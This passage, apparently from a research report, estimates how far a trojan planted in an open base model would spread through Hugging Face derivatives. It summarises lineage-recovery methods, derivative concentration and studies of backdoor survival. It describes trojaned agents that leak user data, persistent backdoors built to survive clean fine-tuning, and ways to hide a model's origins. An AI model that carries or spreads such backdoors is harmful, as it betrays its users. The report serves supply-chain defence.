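Omissions also depend on the habits of individual uploaders. In a request titled *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, Hugging Face employee julien-c asked the repackager bartowski to fill in the field, and bartowski agreed to include it from then on. A repackager can publish hundreds of models, so one person's habit may determine whether a large group of descendants is visible.

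### How missing links compound

A descendant three steps from the base is connected to it only if all three links exist. If uploaders declare each link with probability 0.685, independently of the others, the chance that all three exist is 0.685³, or 32%. The chance is 47% for two steps and 15% for five.

In the toy tree, three of the six descendants are two steps from the base. An analyst using only declared links would find 3.5 of the six on average and estimate an expected reach of about 2.1. The true expected reach is 3.5, so the estimate would be 39% too low even if the survival rates were exactly right.

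The 32% is only a rough guide, mainly because omissions are not independent. In the extreme case, uploaders in 68.5% of lines of descent would always name the parent and uploaders in the rest never would, so 68.5% of descendants would stay connected at any depth. The actual share is probably between the two figures. Merges also keep more descendants connected, because a merged model needs only one complete path to the base.

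For a particular base model, though, the loss depends heavily on which links are missing. In the toy tree, the map loses four of the six descendants if the fine-tune lists no parent, but only one if one of the quantizations lists no parent.

With 251 derivatives in the sample, sampling error alone puts recall between about 63% and 74%, or between 25% and 41% over three steps. The sample included only popular text-generation models, so recall could be higher or lower for image models or little-used fine-tunes. Recall is probably above average for adapters, because the loading software needs the base model's name to run them and usually finds it in the configuration file.

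### Repairs from text and configuration files

The easiest way to repair a missing link is to read the model card, where the uploader may have named the parent in the text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models, nearly all fine-tunes, after the benchmark's makers had removed the base_model field from the cards. A simple program that picked the first model name mentioned in the card found the right parent 54.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a trained method that used only the structure of the graph. Accuracy may be lower for real gaps, because the benchmark uses models with a known parent, and uploaders who leave the field empty may also write shorter cards.

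Model card text can also be vague. Rahman and colleagues searched for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2", but Llama 2 is a family with several checkpoints. If only one of them has a trojan, the phrase isn't enough to tell whether the fine-tuned model is at risk.

A model's configuration file can also hint at its base model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file of the chatbot bigjoedata/rockchatbot, which includes the entry "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", presumably the model its maker started from. This kind of entry is worth checking, though it may contain only the name of a folder on someone's computer.

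Ajibode and colleagues used configuration files to infer which operation produced a derived model when only its parent is known. Derived models tend to lose general settings, such as the default temperature, and gain specific ones, such as the details of a quantization. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of these settings and the hub's tags. In their collection of 317,133 language models, filling in the missing operations raised the number of chains with a known operation at every step from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains. The operations are needed to choose survival rates when estimating the blast radius, although filling them in adds no new descendants to the tree. The classifiers always predict an operation, so some of the predictions will be wrong.

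### Recovering an ancestor from the weights

A model's weights usually reveal its origins, even if its documentation doesn't. A fine-tune's weights stay close to its parent's, whereas two models trained from scratch have unrelated weights even if their design is identical.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned this into a tool that checks a model in about two minutes without a graphics processor. It works as follows:

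1. The tool reads the index at the start of the weight file, which lists the position and shape of every matrix. It then downloads only the parts it needs, about 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model.
2. From each of the main matrices it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape give samples from exactly the same places.
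3. It compares the samples with those of 37 known foundation models. One measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sets of weights are nearly proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The others compare how spread out the weights are in each layer, some small vectors that the tool reads in full, and the matrices' singular values, which stay the same if someone rotates or reorders the weights.
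4. A statistical model combines the four measures into a probability of descent. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and an unresolved family resemblance between 0.50 and 0.90. If two related bases score within 0.03 of each other, it declares a tie.

A model's cosine similarity to its parent can be much higher than its similarity to an unrelated model. For example, a 4-bit quantization of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

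Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose origins the publishers had documented, with eight candidate parents for each. They scored 13 of the 15, and the true parent ranked first every time. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, for gemma-2b-it, so the tool can restore the link that Google left out. The tool produced no false positives among 107 pairs of unrelated models, and the highest probability for any of those pairs was 0.66.

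They set aside the other two models in advance because they expected the tool to abstain. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, while its parent has 32, and the tool found no match. The second was a quantization in a packed format that the tool can't fully read.

The samples are too small to support a search of the whole hub. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false-accusation rate of up to about 2.8%. Checking a million unlinked models against 37 bases means 37 million comparisons, so even a rate of one in 10,000 would add 3,700 false links. A score of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%. The 107 pairs also left out close relatives, such as a fine-tune of Mistral v0.1 paired with Mistral v0.3, which are the hard cases when only one checkpoint in a family has the trojan.

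A match also shows only which foundation model a descendant comes from, not how many steps separate them. That is enough to add the descendant to the count, but not to work out its survival probability.

### Reading the ingredients of a merge

The same samples can show what went into a merge. Most merging methods compute each new weight as a weighted sum of the parents' weights, with shares that add up to 1. Because the samples come from the same positions in every model, the merged model's sample y is approximately the same sum of the parents' samples:

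y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Solving this directly for the shares α gives unreliable answers, because fine-tunes of the same base are almost identical and many combinations fit about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base's sample x₀ from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Only the changes from each parent's own training remain. These usually point in very different directions, so the parents' shares become easy to tell apart. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the method gave shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in the published recipe.

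If one parent has a trojan, that parent's share indicates how much the merge has diluted the trojan, which is better evidence than a single survival rate applied to all merges. But the investigator has to supply the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model and included its more distant ancestors, the method assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. The tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but the shares alone would have been misleading.

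### Finding the direction and order of descent

Measuring how similar two models are does not show which came first. The similarity score in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated related from unrelated models in tests on small networks and GPT-2, but it is the same whichever model comes first. If the trojan was introduced in a fine-tuned model, that model's children are at risk but its parent is not, so investigators need to know which is which.

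Horwitz and colleagues mostly solve this with upload times. Among more than 400,000 documented links, the parent was the older model in 99.73% of cases. They measure the distance between models' weights using 100 sampled neurons per model, sort the models by upload time, and then search for each model's parent among its nearest neighbours. For merged models, they use the documented parents where these are known, because merging software typically lists them in the model card.

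Quantizations and groups of very similar models need special rules. A quantization is so close to its original that either could pass for the parent of later models, so the method assumes that quantizations have no children, which is true of 99.41% of them. A group of very similar models may be successive checkpoints from one training run, each the parent of the next, or parallel experiments that all started from the same parent. The method assumes they are successive checkpoints if the models closest in weights are also closest in upload time.

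On three real families from Hugging Face, the method found the right parent for 78.9% of models (Qwen2.5-0.5B), 80.4% (Llama-3.2-1B) and 85.1% (Stable Diffusion 2). An earlier weight-based method scored 32.8%, 19.3% and 50.5%. Without the rule about quantizations, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.6%. The researchers kept at most three childless derivatives of each model to make the downloads manageable, so the results may not carry over to complete families.

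An error rate of about 20% matters less if the base is the compromised model than if the trojan entered partway down the tree. All the models in a test came from one family, so a model with the wrong parent was still connected to the right base. When the base is compromised, these mistakes change the estimated path and its survival rates but not the number of descendants. Upload times don't help with models from before March 2022, and they can mislead when a publisher has deleted a parent and uploaded it again, because the parent may look younger than its children.

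Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, determine direction without upload times or weights. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, needs only the probability that each model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning on a task, such as summarising news, makes a model assign a higher probability to the correct answers for that task, and its children inherit much of the increase. The method has four steps:

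1. For each task, collect 100 questions with correct answers, and measure the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) that every model assigns to those answers.
2. For each ordered pair of models, calculate how much the average changes from the first to the second on every task. If the first is the parent, one task should rise and the others should stay about the same. If it is a grandparent, two tasks should rise. If it is a child, one should fall.
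3. Score the pair by taking the largest rise and subtracting either the second-largest rise or the size of the largest fall, whichever is greater. With invented changes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on three tasks, a parent would score 0.7. A grandparent with changes of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would score only 0.2.
4. Choose the tree with the highest total score.

TRACE-Edge was tested on 25 small trees of seven or nine models, built from Llama and Qwen bases. It found the right parent for 74.0% of models when the questions came from the actual fine-tuning data, and for 55.8% when they were different questions of the same kind. Guessing that every model is a direct child of the base would have been right 31.7% of the time. Comparing weights instead recovered every parent-child pair in all 25 trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

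The conditions were also easier than on the hub. The researchers knew the base and all the fine-tuning tasks, no models were missing, and there were no merges. TRACE-Edge has no equivalent of modelDNA's false-accusation rate, because it gives every model in the set a parent and would do the same for an unrelated one. On Hugging Face, where the weights and upload times are public, comparing weights is better. TRACE-Edge is more useful for a model that a company offers only through an API, if the API returns probabilities.

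Someone might also falsely claim credit for a successful model by presenting a close relative of it as its parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) proposes a test for such claims. The test builds a third model from the difference between the two models' weights and checks whether the behaviour of all three is consistent with fine-tuning. It needs both models' weights and the claimed parent's starting weights, so it is better suited to settling a dispute than to searching the hub.

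An investigator can include all these uncertain links in a simulation by giving each one a probability. A link with a probability of 0.8 would appear in 80% of the runs, and the spread in the results would reflect uncertainty about the tree as well as about survival.

### What stays invisible

Weight comparisons can't find distilled models, since these inherit no weights. Thakur and Khoury's score correctly grouped them with the unrelated models. Anyone worried that a trojan's behaviour could pass through training data would have to trace distilled models by other means.

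People can also hide a model's origins on purpose. Reordering or rotating the weights in the right way defeats three of modelDNA's four measures without changing the model's behaviour. Bin Adil and Aamir rely on the fourth measure, the singular values, to catch this, but say they cannot guard against someone with the resources to retrain the model.

The largest gap is probably private models. A company that downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on its own data and runs it internally leaves no repository to examine. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public hubs. Even a complete family tree of Hugging Face would therefore give only a lower bound on the number of descendants.

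## Measuring how far descendants concentrate on a few checkpoints

Most base models have only a handful of known descendants, so a trojan in a typical one would spread to few other models, but a few base models have tens of thousands. Chen and colleagues sorted the linked models in their June 2025 map into clusters, each made up of a base model with no declared parent and all its known descendants. Of the 25,184 clusters, 80.2% contained five or fewer models, 88.4% contained ten or fewer, and only 117 clusters contained more than 1,000.

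### The ten largest clusters

| Base model | Publisher | Models in cluster | Direct children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 32,554 | 32,497 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Black Forest Labs | 32,325 | 32,173 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Alibaba | 30,617 | 30,580 |
| gemma-2b | Google | 23,872 | 23,792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 13,725 | at most 3,997 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral AI | 11,187 | at most 3,997 |
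| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 9,932 | at most 3,997 |
| gemma-7b | Google | 9,871 | 9,569 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | Hugging Face | 9,510 | 9,205 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | Meta | 9,261 | at most 3,997 |

FLUX.1-dev generates images, and the other nine work with text. Chen and colleagues report the number of direct children only for the ten checkpoints with the most. The tenth has 3,997, so the four checkpoints missing from that list have at most 3,997 each.

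Chen and colleagues report that the ten largest clusters contain 173,593 models, or 30.7% of all linked models, but that total covers only the first nine rows. All ten rows add up to 182,854, or 32.3%. Both percentages are somewhat too high as shares of distinct models, because a merged model is counted in the cluster of every base it descends from. With an average of 29 models per cluster, the cluster sizes add up to about 730,000, though the map has only 566,022 linked models. Missing links tend to lower the percentages.

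### Wide trees and deep trees

Fewer than 60 of the 32,553 descendants in the Qwen1.5-0.5B cluster are more than one step from the base model. In the Llama-3.1-8B cluster, at least 71% of descendants are two or more steps away. The difference matters because a trojan is usually more likely to reach a child than a great-grandchild.

Laufer and colleagues measured the shape of family trees with structural virality, which Goel and colleagues developed in 2016 to distinguish broadcasts from person-to-person spread. Structural virality is the average number of steps between two members of a tree, taken over all pairs and ignoring the direction of descent. If a tree has a base and six direct children, six pairs are the base and a child, one step apart, and fifteen are two children, two steps apart. The average is (6 × 1 + 15 × 2) / 21 = 1.71.

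The next table compares three trees of seven models. To isolate the effect of shape, every step has the same survival rate of 0.5.

| Shape | Structural virality | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|
| Six direct children | 1.71 | 3.0 |
| The toy tree (three children, three grandchildren) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| A single line of six descendants | 2.67 | 0.98 |

The gap widens as trees grow. A base with only direct children scores below 2 no matter how many it has, while a single line of 1,000 models scores about 334.

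Laufer and colleagues found that structural virality was quite low in many trees, so most of them look like broadcasts. Their counts of fine-tunes are consistent with this. Only 40,922 of the 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent (21%) had a parent that was itself a fine-tune.

Structural virality ignores the base's position in the tree, which makes it less useful for estimating reach. Suppose a base has one fine-tune, and that fine-tune has five quantizations. The tree has the same star shape as a base with six children and the same score of 1.71, but the expected reach is 1.75 instead of 3 because the centre of the star is one step below the base. The average number of steps from the base, which Laufer and colleagues also plotted, is a better measure for an investigator.

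A few trees are very deep. The longest chain that Chen and colleagues found has 40 steps, and Laufer and colleagues also report trees nearly 40 generations deep. Even if a trojan had a 90% chance of surviving each step, it would have only a 1.5% chance of surviving all 40. But this chain runs from Cohere's c4ai-command-r-v01 to a model called command-r-1-layer, which suggests that someone removed the layers one at a time and uploaded each result. The steps are therefore probably not ordinary training, although the hub labels all 40 as fine-tunes. The next three longest chains, with 28, 23 and 22 steps, consist mostly or entirely of merges.

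The average chain in the map has six steps, but this is a poor measure of how far a typical model is from its base. One heavily merged model at the bottom of a deep tree can account for hundreds of long chains, while each direct child of Qwen1.5-0.5B usually accounts for one short chain.

### Two indices of concentration

Economists have two standard ways to express concentration as a single number. One is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which here is the sum of the squares of each base model's share of descendants. If four base models have 70, 10, 10 and 10 descendants, the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. If they have 25 each, it is 0.25. The index approaches 0 when there are many small shares and equals 1 when one base model has all the descendants.

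The HHI is the average share of descendants at risk if we pick a descendant at random and its base is compromised. In the example, there is a 70% chance that the base has 70% of the descendants and a 30% chance that it has 10%, so the average is 52%.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average difference between two members of a group, divided by twice the group's average. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a tiny minority of a large group has nearly everything. For the four base models with 70, 10, 10 and 10 descendants, it is 0.45.

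The HHI and the Gini coefficient can give very different impressions of the same data. Chen and colleagues did not calculate either, but their published cluster sizes are enough for rough limits. The ten largest clusters contribute about 0.013 to the HHI, and the thousands of smaller ones can add at most another 0.016. The Gini coefficient is at least 0.75. Cluster sizes are therefore extremely unequal, but no single checkpoint dominates. Compromising the base of a randomly chosen linked model would put about 1–3% of linked models at risk on average. An attacker who could choose any base in the table would put only slightly more of them at risk, at 2–6%.

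*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracks both indices for downloads, which measure use rather than descent, from June 2020 to August 2025. Concentration was highest before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. At the start of 2021, the HHI was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which is almost certainly a mistake because grouping developers by country can't lower the index.) Concentration then fell, especially in early 2024, after the image generator Stable Diffusion had led thousands of people to publish their own variants. In 2025 it began to rise again for models, developers and countries, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

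### Qwen's share of new derivatives

The rise of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is even clearer in the choice of base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the derivatives of about 1,500 well-known language models. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The French company Mistral peaked earlier, at 57% in December 2023.

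Developers of language models have thus tended to favour one family at a time, and the favourite has changed twice in just over two years. Qwen's 69% share alone contributes 0.48 to an HHI calculated across families, compared with 0.32 for Mistral's share at its peak.

Lambert and Brand's count excludes image models, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and copies repackaged in GGUF and similar formats. Those exclusions make sense for measuring what developers choose to build on, but a blast-radius estimate should include repackaged copies because they can also carry a trojan.

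A publisher's nationality or brand is also a poor guide to a model's base. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises an August 2026 Hugging Face report. According to the report, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights released in the United States in the first seven months of the year were fine-tunes, quantizations or other adaptations of Chinese models.

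### Why the totals for Qwen disagree

Published totals for Qwen's derivatives range from 113,000 to over 300,000. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 models when including every model that tags Qwen. The August report, which the technology analysis firm Constellation Research quotes at length, put the number at 151,448. The day after the August report appeared, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba had stated a total of more than 300,000. The newest figure, from Hugging Face's autumn report of 30 November, is more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news story *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

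Three of these figures (113,000, then 151,448, then 170,000) appear to belong to one series that counts models built on Qwen. The first increase, about 38,000, is slightly too large for the dates. Hugging Face reported 180–210 new Qwen derivatives a day from January to July, which would add fewer than 30,000 between the spring report of 17 March and the end of July. The spring total may have come from data a couple of months old.

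The 200,000 figure uses a looser definition. A tag can mention Qwen for reasons other than inherited weights, so this count probably includes some models that could not have inherited a trojan from Qwen. It may also include real derivatives whose uploaders left the base_model field empty.

Alibaba's total of 300,000 is harder to explain, because Rai does not report how the company counted. CCPIT, the Chinese government's trade promotion body, contrasts it with 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that Alibaba included other sites. A looser definition could also account for much of the gap, since the count of models that tag Qwen would have reached about 268,000 by August if it grew as fast as the narrower count. Adding totals from several sites risks counting the same model twice, because developers often upload one model to more than one site.

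Among the August figures, 151,448 is the best starting point for estimating a blast radius, but it might leave out some of Qwen's descendants. The same report ranks organisations by the number of derivatives built on their models, and Unsloth, a repackager, is third after Alibaba and Google. Unsloth publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other people's models, many of them Qwen's. If Hugging Face credited a fine-tune of one of these Qwen copies only to Unsloth, the fine-tune is missing from Qwen's total, even though its weights came from Qwen. The ranking also shows how much an attacker could gain by taking over a single repackager.

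The 113,000 Qwen derivatives in the spring report are about 15% of the 750,495 linked models that Wei and colleagues found in February 2026, far below Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives. The 69% covers one month's additions to a filtered list of language models, while the 15% covers everything still on the hub, including image models and derivatives from before Qwen became popular.

### A family is not a checkpoint

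Even an exact count of Qwen's descendants would overstate the reach of one trojan, because Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. Changing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B would put its descendants (about 9,900 in June 2025) at risk, but none of the 32,000 models derived from Qwen1.5-0.5B. The matrices in these two models have different shapes, so Alibaba could not have made one by fine-tuning the other. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of Qwen as separate families because each is available as its own base model.

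The 460 models aren't all independent. In December 2026 the Qwen account on Hugging Face published Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8, whose name indicates an 8-bit version of another Qwen model. A trojan in the original could pass to that version before any outside developer modified it. The relevant count is the number of separately trained checkpoints in the family, which is smaller than 460.

One attack could still affect several of these checkpoints if it entered through something they share in training, most likely the training text. Companies often train several sizes of a model on much the same data, and Souly and colleagues found that a similar number of poisoned documents worked at every size they tested. An attack could also enter through the shared example conversations used to turn raw checkpoints into chat models, but it would then affect only the chat models and their descendants.

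Sharing the data does not guarantee that the trojan takes hold in every model. Each training run is a separate opportunity for it to fail, so the estimate for a family is a sum over its checkpoints:

expected reach of the attack = sum over checkpoints of (probability that the checkpoint has the trojan × expected reach from that checkpoint)

Suppose a family has three separately trained checkpoints with expected reaches of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. If an attacker tampers with the weights of the checkpoint with the largest reach, the expected reach of the attack is 5,000. If the attacker instead poisons data that all three share, and the trojan ends up in each checkpoint with probability 0.6, the expected reach is 0.6 × 9,000 = 5,400. This is only slightly higher, although the poisoning could reach 9,000.

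Qwen's growth does not necessarily mean that one trojan can reach a larger share of models, because developers who choose Qwen can build on many different checkpoints. Qwen's share of new derivatives indicates how many depend on Alibaba's data and training methods, but it is a poor measure of how many depend on any one file.

### The bulk-upload problem

Surprisingly, the largest cluster in the table is that of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from early 2024. It had more than twice as many derivatives as Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues' weekly snapshots show how the ten clusters changed over 16 weeks.

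| Base model | 12 March 2025 | 2 July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,535 | 32,560 | +25 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,653 | 30,621 | −32 |
| gemma-2b | 23,896 | 23,885 | −11 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22,725 | 32,796 | +10,071 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,919 | 13,875 | +2,956 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 10,288 | 11,221 | +933 |
| gemma-7b | 9,754 | 9,871 | +117 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 8,710 | 9,299 | +589 |
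| distilbert-base-uncased | 8,285 | 9,573 | +1,288 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | at most 7,129 | 9,999 | at least +2,870 |

Three of the four largest clusters in March had almost stopped growing. Mistral-7B-v0.1 and distilbert-base-uncased are older and were still gaining descendants, so age alone doesn't explain this. A model rarely gains 32,000 derivatives in about a year and then a net 25 in four months. Nearly all the descendants in these three clusters are also direct children, which means almost nothing was built on the derivatives themselves. This pattern fits automated uploading better than thousands of developers choosing the same small model.

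Lambert and Brand offer a partial explanation. Their chart of new derivatives shows an outlying jump in Qwen's share in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam that got past their requirement of more than five downloads. Both Qwen1.5 models were available by then, so the spam may well be the same batch of uploads. But Lambert and Brand do not name the checkpoints, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues identify who uploaded the models or why. The outlier also casts doubt on Lambert and Brand's statement that Qwen became the leading base model as early as June 2024, especially as they put Meta in the lead for the second half of that year.

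Whatever their cause, these clusters distort comparisons of derivative counts. The two Qwen1.5 clusters contained 63,181 models in July 2025. If those models are still on the hub and Hugging Face included them in its August 2026 total, they make up 42% of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives. According to the same report, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, but without the two clusters the ratio would be about 2.7. The gemma-2b cluster alone could account for 29% of Google's 82,506 derivatives.

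The combined share of the ten largest clusters was shrinking. They held 32% of existing linked models but received only 18.2% of new ones each week, partly because three of them had stopped growing. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe a "rich-get-richer" pattern in which the largest clusters keep attracting new models.

An investigator can check for bulk uploads by sorting a base model's derivatives by account and creation date. Thousands of models uploaded by a few accounts within weeks, under names that follow a pattern, probably came from a script. Uploads spread across many accounts may also be scripted, because one person can register several accounts. The investigator can also look for signs of real use, such as further derivatives or steady downloads.

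A count of models should include bulk uploads, because a trojan could work in them as well as in any other derivative, but an estimate should show them separately. If a base has 32,000 derivatives and 30,000 of them came from a script, a survival rate of 0.9 gives an expected reach of 28,800 models, only 1,800 of which someone made for a purpose. If the script used the same training settings each time, a trojan would probably survive in most of the 30,000 or in very few.

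## How often a trojan survives each kind of derivation

A base model with 30,000 descendants could pass a trojan to nearly all of them or to very few, depending on how each alteration affects the trojan. The toy tree used invented survival rates. Measuring real ones requires experiments in which researchers put a trojan in a model, alter the model as an ordinary developer would, and compare the attack success rate before and after. Several experiments have done this for fine-tuning. The rates below for adapters, quantization and merging rest mostly on reasoning and indirect evidence.

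### Fine-tuning on clean data

A developer's own training examples almost never contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly discourage the trojan. If the trojan disappears, it is because the training happened to change the weights it depends on.

Some of the highest survival figures come from AI agents, which are models that act by calling tools or clicking through websites. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a trojan that made an agent send the user's private information to an outside server. They fine-tuned trojaned Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 tool-use examples. For web browsing, they used the dataset that had originally contained the poison, with the poisoned records removed, and the rate stayed at 100%. The agents also got better at their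 normal tasks at first, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect a trojan.

These figures are probably near the top of the range, because poisoned examples made up half of the training data for one starting model and a quarter for the other. An attacker can poison a model that heavily when publishing their own, but not when slipping poisoned pages into another company's training data.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of giving it examples to copy. This time poisoned examples made up only 5% of the starting model's data. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, the agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent could earn it while still leaking the user's data.

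The prompt-leaking trojan in *MetaBackdoor* lost much more of its effectiveness. Before the fine-tune on news articles, it worked on every test input at least three tokens over its length threshold, and afterwards it worked on about 40%. Part of the drop may be due to the task, since classifying news trains a model to answer with a short label, which could suppress a trojan that outputs a long passage. A fine-tune for general conversation might weaken it less.

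### Naive and persistent trojans

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of trojan in three small models. The trojans targeted the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean examples of that same task, which is a hard test for a trojan, and then on maths and programming problems with some clean examples of the original task mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, at release and after each round.

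| Trojan | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with a fixed trigger | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| With a trigger tuned for strength | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Edited directly into the weights | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Built to persist | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The type of trojan affected survival more than anything else. The same clean training that removed a naive trojan from Qwen2.5-1.5B had no measurable effect on the one built to persist. How often a trojan worked at release was also a poor predictor of how long it would last. The edited trojans never worked on more than 69% of inputs, but after two rounds they worked much more often than the tuned ones, which had started at 100%.

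A trojan can also come back. The tuned trojan in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 4% in the first round and rose to 17% in the second, though both rounds used clean data. A developer who declared the model clean based on a test after the first round would have been too optimistic.

The persistent trojan survived in several variations on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the two rounds in reverse order, its attack success rate was 99% and then 98%. The rate stayed at 100% when the trojan targeted maths problems instead, and when the later training used a similar task with five grades of sentiment.

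The trojan did weaken when the researchers left the original task out of the second round. The attack success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the original task, which the trojan was attached to, fell from 94% to 81%. Most developers want to keep a base model's existing abilities, and the usual ways of doing so also help to keep this kind of trojan.

### Continued pretraining

Some developers keep training a base model on large amounts of general text before they specialise it. Souly and colleagues tested how this affects the language-switching trojan in Pythia-6.9B. They mixed the poison into the training data in three ways, trained until the trojan worked nearly every time, and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. That is a little over 1% of the model's pretraining run, and probably far more text than a typical fine-tune uses.

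How quickly the attack success rate declined depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three versions, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which way of poisoning lasts longest. Still, the result suggests that a measurement taken soon after fine-tuning starts can be misleading about how well a trojan will survive later.

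### Model size

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that larger models kept less of a planted bias. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text, adding a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example conversations (instruction tuning). They measured the bias by how often a model preferred a statement favouring the promoted company to the same statement with the names swapped.

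The next table shows how many percentage points higher that preference was in a model whose training text was 0.1% poison than in a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | Before instruction tuning | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

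More poison did not help the bias survive instruction tuning. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, a hundredth as much poison left a bias of 2.3 points after tuning, almost the same as the 2.6 in the table. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so differences this small may be noise.

Concluding that large base models lose trojans would be risky. This bias had no trigger, so it is not a trojan in the strict sense, and ordinary example conversations can correct a general bias much more easily than a response to a rare cue. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the naive and tuned trojans faded much more in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, but the persistent trojan worked equally well in both. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents with 7 billion weights, larger than any of these models, and those agents kept their trojan. Graf and colleagues themselves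 cite earlier work in which trojans survived safety training.

### What real derivatives inherit

Chen and colleagues instead tested models that people had already published. They selected 105 parent-child links between popular models on Hugging Face: 75 fine-tunes, 12 quantizations of four models, and 18 links between eight merged models and their parents. They ran each parent and child through the same three tests. The first used news articles to measure hallucination, meaning made-up facts. The second measured jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The third measured prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model is processing.

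These are only indirect evidence of whether a trojan survives, useful because they show how much each operation disturbs behaviour that the developer probably wasn't trying to change. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary training examples can easily make a model more or less cautious in general but rarely contain a trojan's trigger.

Of the 75 fine-tunes, Chen and colleagues identified 19 that had changed all the weights and 16 that had trained only a small set of them, mostly through adapters. The other 40 used less common or undocumented methods. The table shows the median change from parent to child in percentage points, with the range in brackets, excluding outliers.

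| Test | Full fine-tunes | Adapter-type fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −6 (−21 to +7) | 0 (−1 to 0) |
| Jailbreaks | −3 (−15 to +36) | −4 (−9 to +1) |
| Prompt injection | +22 (+16 to +36) | 0 (−8 to +3) |

Full fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour a lot, but in no consistent direction. Adapter-type training mostly left it unchanged, although a few models changed sharply on prompt injection.

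### Adapters

Since the base model's weights stay frozen, an adapter would have to learn an opposing response to the trigger to cancel the trojan, and clean training data wouldn't teach it one. It could still weaken the trojan by accident if it pushed the model so strongly towards a new style of answer that the malicious output was no longer the most likely one.

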